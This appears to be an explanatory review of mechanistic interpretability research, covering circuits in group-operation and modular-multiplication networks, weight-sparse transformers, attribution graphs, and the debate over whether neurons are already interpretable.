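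Both accounts had evidence behind them. Chughtai and colleagues found that each neuron's weights are a combination of matrix entries from a single representation. Stander and colleagues found that the weights are nearly constant across each coset, and several causal interventions they ran did not contradict their account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later confirmed both patterns in every network they examined in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*.

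But the patterns leave much of the computation unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how the neurons multiply matrices. In the coset account, many sets of weights cancel when they should, but only some of them would give the network high accuracy.

The causal interventions were also a weaker test of the coset account than they seemed, because Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated the interventions on a network that the account can't describe.

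### Arrows that change places

The explanation that Wu and colleagues propose is easiest to see with three objects. Draw three arrows of length 1 from a central point, 120° apart. Each of the six ways to rearrange the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the arrows onto one another. The network has a neuron for each ordered pair of arrows b and b′, so nine in all. The neuron's activation is

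max( 0, b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′ )

where the dots are dot products and a is a vector that all nine neurons share. The neuron changes the logit of each possible answer z by −b·ρ(z)b′ times its activation.

If the right answer xy moves b′ onto b, the two terms in the activation are equal and the neuron is off. So whenever the neuron is active, xy does not move b′ onto b, and the neuron lowers the logits of the candidates that do. This explanation agrees with the coset account and adds the sizes that were missing from it.

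Suppose the dot products of a with the three arrows are 1, 0 and −1. Then for any x and y, three neurons are active, with activations of 1, 2 and 1, though which three depends on x and y. An arrow's dot product is 1 with itself and −½ with either of the others. For the right answer, each active neuron compares two different arrows, so the logit is ½ · (1 + 2 + 1) = 2. For each of the five wrong answers, at least one active neuron compares an arrow with itself, which lowers the logit to ½ or −1.

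For S₅, the simplest version has five arrows in four dimensions and needs 25 neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that any function of one of a neuron's inputs that has both earlier patterns must have this form. Their new contribution is to explain how each neuron's input and output weights fit together and how the neurons combine.

The account also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The one learned less often needs at least ten arrows, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25. Wu and colleagues already knew this result, so this is a fit, not a prediction, but neither earlier account explained it.

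### Checking the three accounts with proofs

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs of accuracy, like those for the Max-of-K models. Their method builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the margin between the right answer's logit and the next highest in the idealized network, and the most the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. An input counts as correct only if the margin is larger than this difference. The idealized network treats all inputs symmetrically, so checking its accuracy takes a single forward pass.

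They trained 100 networks on S₅. Running all 14,400 pairs of inputs took 2.2 seconds per network on average, while a proof based on the arrows took 0.75 seconds.

| Account | Evidence for it | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix representations | Weight pattern in all networks examined | Doesn't explain how neurons multiply matrices |
| Cosets | Weight pattern in all networks examined, and interventions that did not contradict it | Proven accuracy of 0% in all 100 networks |
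| Arrows | Proven accuracy of at least 95% in 45 of 100 networks | Proven accuracy of about 0% in roughly half |

The bounds for the arrows are either near 100% or 0%. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of the networks actually differ from the explanation. In some, the vector a is not the same for all neurons, and in others some pairs of arrows have no neuron. In the 55 networks with neither problem, the average proven accuracy was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. They suspect that the networks lacking neurons for some pairs approximate the full sum, much as the Pizza networks approximate an integral.

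The high bound is strong evidence for the arrow explanation, but the 0% bound is only weak evidence against the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn Stander and colleagues' informal account into a calculation, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. Much of the coset explanation also survives as part of the new one.

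### Multiplication by discrete logarithms

Nguyen argues that modular multiplication seemed to need a different kind of algorithm from addition only because earlier studies had put the numbers in the wrong order. Those studies had found that networks trained on multiplication use waves of every frequency, whereas networks trained on addition use only a few.

For a prime modulus, every number except zero is a power of a single base. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 3. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 + 2 = 5, and subtract 4 because the powers repeat every four steps. The answer is 2¹ = 2, which is the remainder when 3 · 4 = 12 is divided by 5. Multiplying nonzero numbers is therefore the same as adding their exponents modulo 4.

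Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113, with the same design and settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. With the numbers in their ordinary order, their embeddings showed no preferred frequencies. Four frequencies stood out when Nguyen sorted the numbers by the exponent that 3 must be raised to, modulo 113, to produce each one. In this new order, 496 of the 512 MLP neurons had more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order.

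The contrast is convincing evidence that the network organizes numbers by their exponents. Nguyen took the new order from the mathematics of the task rather than searching for one that made the network look tidy. The result also agrees with Chughtai and colleagues' finding that networks use the representations of the group they are trained on.

The evidence for the rest of the algorithm is weaker, because Nguyen reports no ablations, swaps or other interventions. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the network fails without the four frequencies, or whether changing an exponent inside the network changes the answer as predicted. Nguyen also says the pattern appears for ten primes and in about 80% of training seeds, but gives no detailed data for either claim. These results don't fully support the name "Discrete-Log Clock", since a Pizza algorithm that worked on exponents would have the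 same circles. Applying Zhong and colleagues' measurements to the exponents could help distinguish the two.

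## Circuits in recent language models

A network that only adds numbers or composes permutations is small enough to run on every possible input. A language model uses the same components for thousands of tasks, so even a simple behaviour can involve a huge number of weights. Some researchers have responded by training language models with far fewer connections. Others study ordinary models, using a substitute model that is easier to interpret or looking again at the neurons themselves.

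### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense model, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero, and gradually lowered the number of weights they kept. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read and write only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

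They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The nodes are much smaller than attention heads. A node can be a single neuron, one number inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

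One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in three steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the last token, an attention head in layer 10 has a query that is always positive. The first neuron supplies the keys, so the head attends to the opening mark.
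3. The second neuron supplies the value that the head copies. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

Suppose the attention score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of ten other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 10) ≈ 98% of the attention. If the second neuron's value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.98 or −0.98.

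If this account is right, changing the second neuron's value from 1 to −1 should make the model predict the wrong kind of closing mark, though the head should still find the opening mark. If we set the first neuron to zero, the head should divide its attention equally among the 11 tokens and write only 0.09, so the model should give the two kinds similar probabilities. Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of individual nodes by activation patching, and spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

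The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues also examined the nodes' activity across the whole training distribution and found that only some kept exactly the same meaning.

### A predicted failure

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with "]" or, if the list is inside another list, with "]]". Gao and colleagues concluded that the model detects each "[", averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and outputs "]]" if the average is high enough.

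For example, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.1 and the model should wrongly choose "]". An unmatched "[" in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake.

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the full model, and dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is good evidence for the averaging step, because a model that counted brackets correctly would make neither mistake. It is weaker evidence about the particular nodes, since any circuit that averages would make the same mistakes. The short description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that belong to the circuit.

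### Smaller circuits, and how well they scored

Gao and colleagues tested the circuits for all 20 tasks by replacing every node outside a circuit with its average activation over the training data. The circuits still reached the target loss. When they ablated only the circuit, performance fell severely. So the circuits are sufficient and necessary under mean ablation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. They also rescaled and shifted each circuit's logits before scoring it, and are unsure whether that is justified. In 2026, Drori raised the possibility that weight-sparse circuits are interpretable but unfaithful.

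The sparse circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training distribution. Part of this difference probably arises because Gao and colleagues removed nodes but counted edges, and in a dense model nearly every pair of nodes in neighbouring layers has an edge. If ten inputs and ten neurons remain, they count as 100 edges, even if only a few matter. The sparse circuits are still much easier to read. For example, the quotation circuit has only 9 edges.

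The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. Larger sparse models were both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### From sparse models back to dense ones

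Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the activations at each layer of one model into those of the other. Training rewarded accurate translation. It also rewarded matches between the dense model's output and the output of hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

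They then changed one number in the sparse model, translated the change, and added it to the dense model's activations. In the first test, the prompt contained a double quotation mark, and they set the number that represents the type of mark to its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" like one beginning with "while", which should end in a colon. The probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

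These results show that the translated directions influence the dense model in the expected way, but not that the dense model uses the sparse model's algorithm. The team chose both numbers by hand, and a learned translation could find a direction that changes the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as distributed alignment search did in GPT-2 small.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's own weights instead. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

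W ≈ AB

This creates a set of intermediate units that each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs. Researchers can then ablate the units one at a time. On tasks including indirect object identification and Greater-Than, Yan and colleagues ranked the units using one set of examples and tested the resulting circuits on another. They report that, in models with up to 27 billion parameters, their circuits usually needed fewer edges than those of competing methods to score equally well on sufficiency and necessity.

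Most of these experiments replaced only one MLP matrix, so they were far from explaining a whole model. Yan and colleagues also scored each circuit against the modified model, which differs slightly from the original. A low edge count makes a circuit easier to study, but researchers still have to work out what its units compute.

### What single weights do

Each circuit above covers one chosen task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked instead whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters across ordinary text. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 rules for those tokens. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

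A good rule covers the places where the weight matters and leaves out the rest. Suppose the model's loss is 2.00, and removing the weight raises it to 2.10. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.01, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.09, those places recover 10%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required at least 75% recovery where the rule applies and at most 25% elsewhere. They also required that the rule apply to no more than half of all tokens, since a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect.

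| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in MLP layers. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share a design and a training text, whereas the other two differ in both. On the original text, Drori's dense model had more than half as many passing weights as the sparse one, but few of them passed reliably in repeated held-out tests (last column). The share of passing weights also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

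Part of the gap may exist because the effects of individual weights are easier to measure in sparse models. A sparse model spreads its computation over fewer weights, so removing one tends to have a larger effect. In a dense model, the effect of a single weight is often so small that numerical noise can obscure it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also emphasise that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.

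### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, a method for tracing circuits in large models already in use. The method first replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of network Goodfire used to study Greater-Than. Many of the transcoder's features are easier to label than the original neurons.

The graph covers a single prompt. Researchers fix every attention weight at its value in the original model and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLPs. The active features then affect one another linearly, so their contributions add up. The graph has a node for each active feature and an edge for each contribution, and researchers remove small contributions to make it readable.

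For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a graph might show that a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with a feature for capitals to promote "Austin". Suppose the feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2 from the Texas feature, 1.5 from the capital feature and 0.5 from error terms, for a total of 4. If the graph is right, removing the Texas feature should halve this total, and replacing the features for Texas with those for California should make the model answer "Sacramento".

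Researchers have to run such interventions on the original model because the graph describes the replacement model. Even if the error terms make the two models match perfectly on the original prompt, they can behave differently after an intervention. The intervention may change the real attention weights and the difference between the transcoder and the MLPs, but the graph treats both as fixed. A successful swap supports the steps it changes on that prompt. It provides little evidence about untested parts of the graph or other prompts.

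Gao and colleagues, who propose an alternative method, name two main weaknesses of this one. First, the graphs don't fully explain attention patterns. A graph can show that a head carried information from "Dallas" to the last word, but not why it attended to "Dallas". Second, the general connections between features are noisy, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt instead of reading one circuit from the weights. Later work made progress on the first problem by tracing how features affect attention scores, but it rarely found simple attention circuits, because several heads often contribute to the same computation. Gao and colleagues also warn that a circuit made of learned features may reflect the features' design as well as the model's mechanism.

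Arora and colleagues use gradients to trace circuits through the model's own neurons, which avoids the need for a replacement model. They found that MLP neurons can be used to describe the model's activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features. If neurons are also easy to understand, replacement models may be unnecessary.

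### Are the neurons already readable?

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued for this view on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He co-wrote the 2020 study that described a neuron responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. IBTimes UK adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

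Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to have several meanings started with one and generalised to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, a neuron's meanings can be unrelated. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99% to 100% of those in the new version's last layer are easy to interpret.

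Cammarata's most widely quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He treats each side of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, as a separate "pole." He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He acknowledges that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations an auditor considers. When he examined smaller samples more closely, considering only strong activations, he found that about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

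News reports often set the 90% beside a figure from 2023, when a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison in GPT-2 XL, the 307,200-neuron model from the 2023 project. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The typical sampling error for such a sample is

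√( 0.7 · 0.3 / 500 ) ≈ 0.02

or 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the increase. But the tools and the criterion for success have changed as well. As the blog thezvi points out, the jump from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like comparison.

Other researchers disagreed about how much the essay changes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but he left the details to a companion paper.

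### A label is not an algorithm

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, the group behind AlgZoo, responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both figures could be correct, because Cammarata's 90% is an estimate of the share of neurons with a recognisable main function, while Hilton's figure refers to how much of the computation anyone can explain.

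A label usually describes the inputs that activate a neuron. In the earlier two-neuron example, the label "the lamp is on" would fit both u₁ and u₂, although only u₁ affects the answer. A claim about the algorithm would also have to specify what later components do with the neuron's output, and therefore what would happen if someone changed that output.

Labels based on strong activations can also miss the combined effect of many weakly active neurons. Suppose one strongly active neuron adds 3 to a word's logit, while 100 weakly active neurons each subtract 0.05. The net change is −2, so the model becomes less likely to choose the word, even though the only neuron with an obvious role promotes it.

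Nanda objected in Hindustan Times that labels for individual neurons may not show what the neurons do in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might seem harmless but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and labeling every neuron would not show which pairs have an effect together that neither neuron has by itself.

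Cammarata's position is more careful than the percentages suggest. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he suggests that a neuron's effect on the signals it receives matters more than what it detects, and that it is better to ask what the neuron lets through than whether it has a single meaning. An answer to that question would be much closer to a claim about an algorithm, and testing it calls for interventions. Removing a group of neurons and seeing "Scar" become "Simba", as in the earlier example, shows only that the group matters. Good labels still help researchers choose which claims to test.

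### Full reverse engineering or useful partial knowledge

The reactions to the essay are part of an older disagreement about what interpretability is for. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for a pragmatic approach that judges methods by how well they work on practical tasks. The team's critics still want to reverse engineer models as completely as possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research orientations, each with its own trade-offs.

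The best argument for the pragmatic side is that nobody knows how to tell when an explanation is complete. If safety depends on ruling out every dangerous combination of neurons, even a very good account of a model may not be enough. But researchers can already test whether partial methods are useful, for example by checking whether a detector for harmful requests catches new examples. If a precise understanding of models will one day be valuable, a rough understanding should already help with something, so a method that never helps may be the wrong approach.

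Supporters of full reverse engineering can reply that practical tasks cover only the problems people already know about. A detector for one kind of deception may miss another, and its success could give users false confidence. A detailed account might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to test for. In a small example, Gao and colleagues worked out from the bracket circuit's mechanism that long lists would make the model fail.

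In a passage that thezvi quotes at length, Cammarata also argues that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which every piece that researchers place limits where the others can go. Someone who looks directly for "deception" has to pick it out from neurons that nobody understands, and the concept may consist of several mechanisms that matter for different reasons. Cammarata suggests that the whole-network approach might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls this highly speculative.

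The disagreement depends largely on whether explanations get easier as they accumulate. The evidence from sparse models is mixed. The quotation circuit has 9 edges, but the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. They also say that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit what full reverse engineering can achieve.

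One of their proposals, which would suit both sides, is to train a sparse model that matches a dense one only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals. This would take fewer resources than explaining the entire model and could give a more detailed account than a detector does. But the account would cover only the chosen inputs, so researchers would still have to test whether the same mechanism operates on other inputs.
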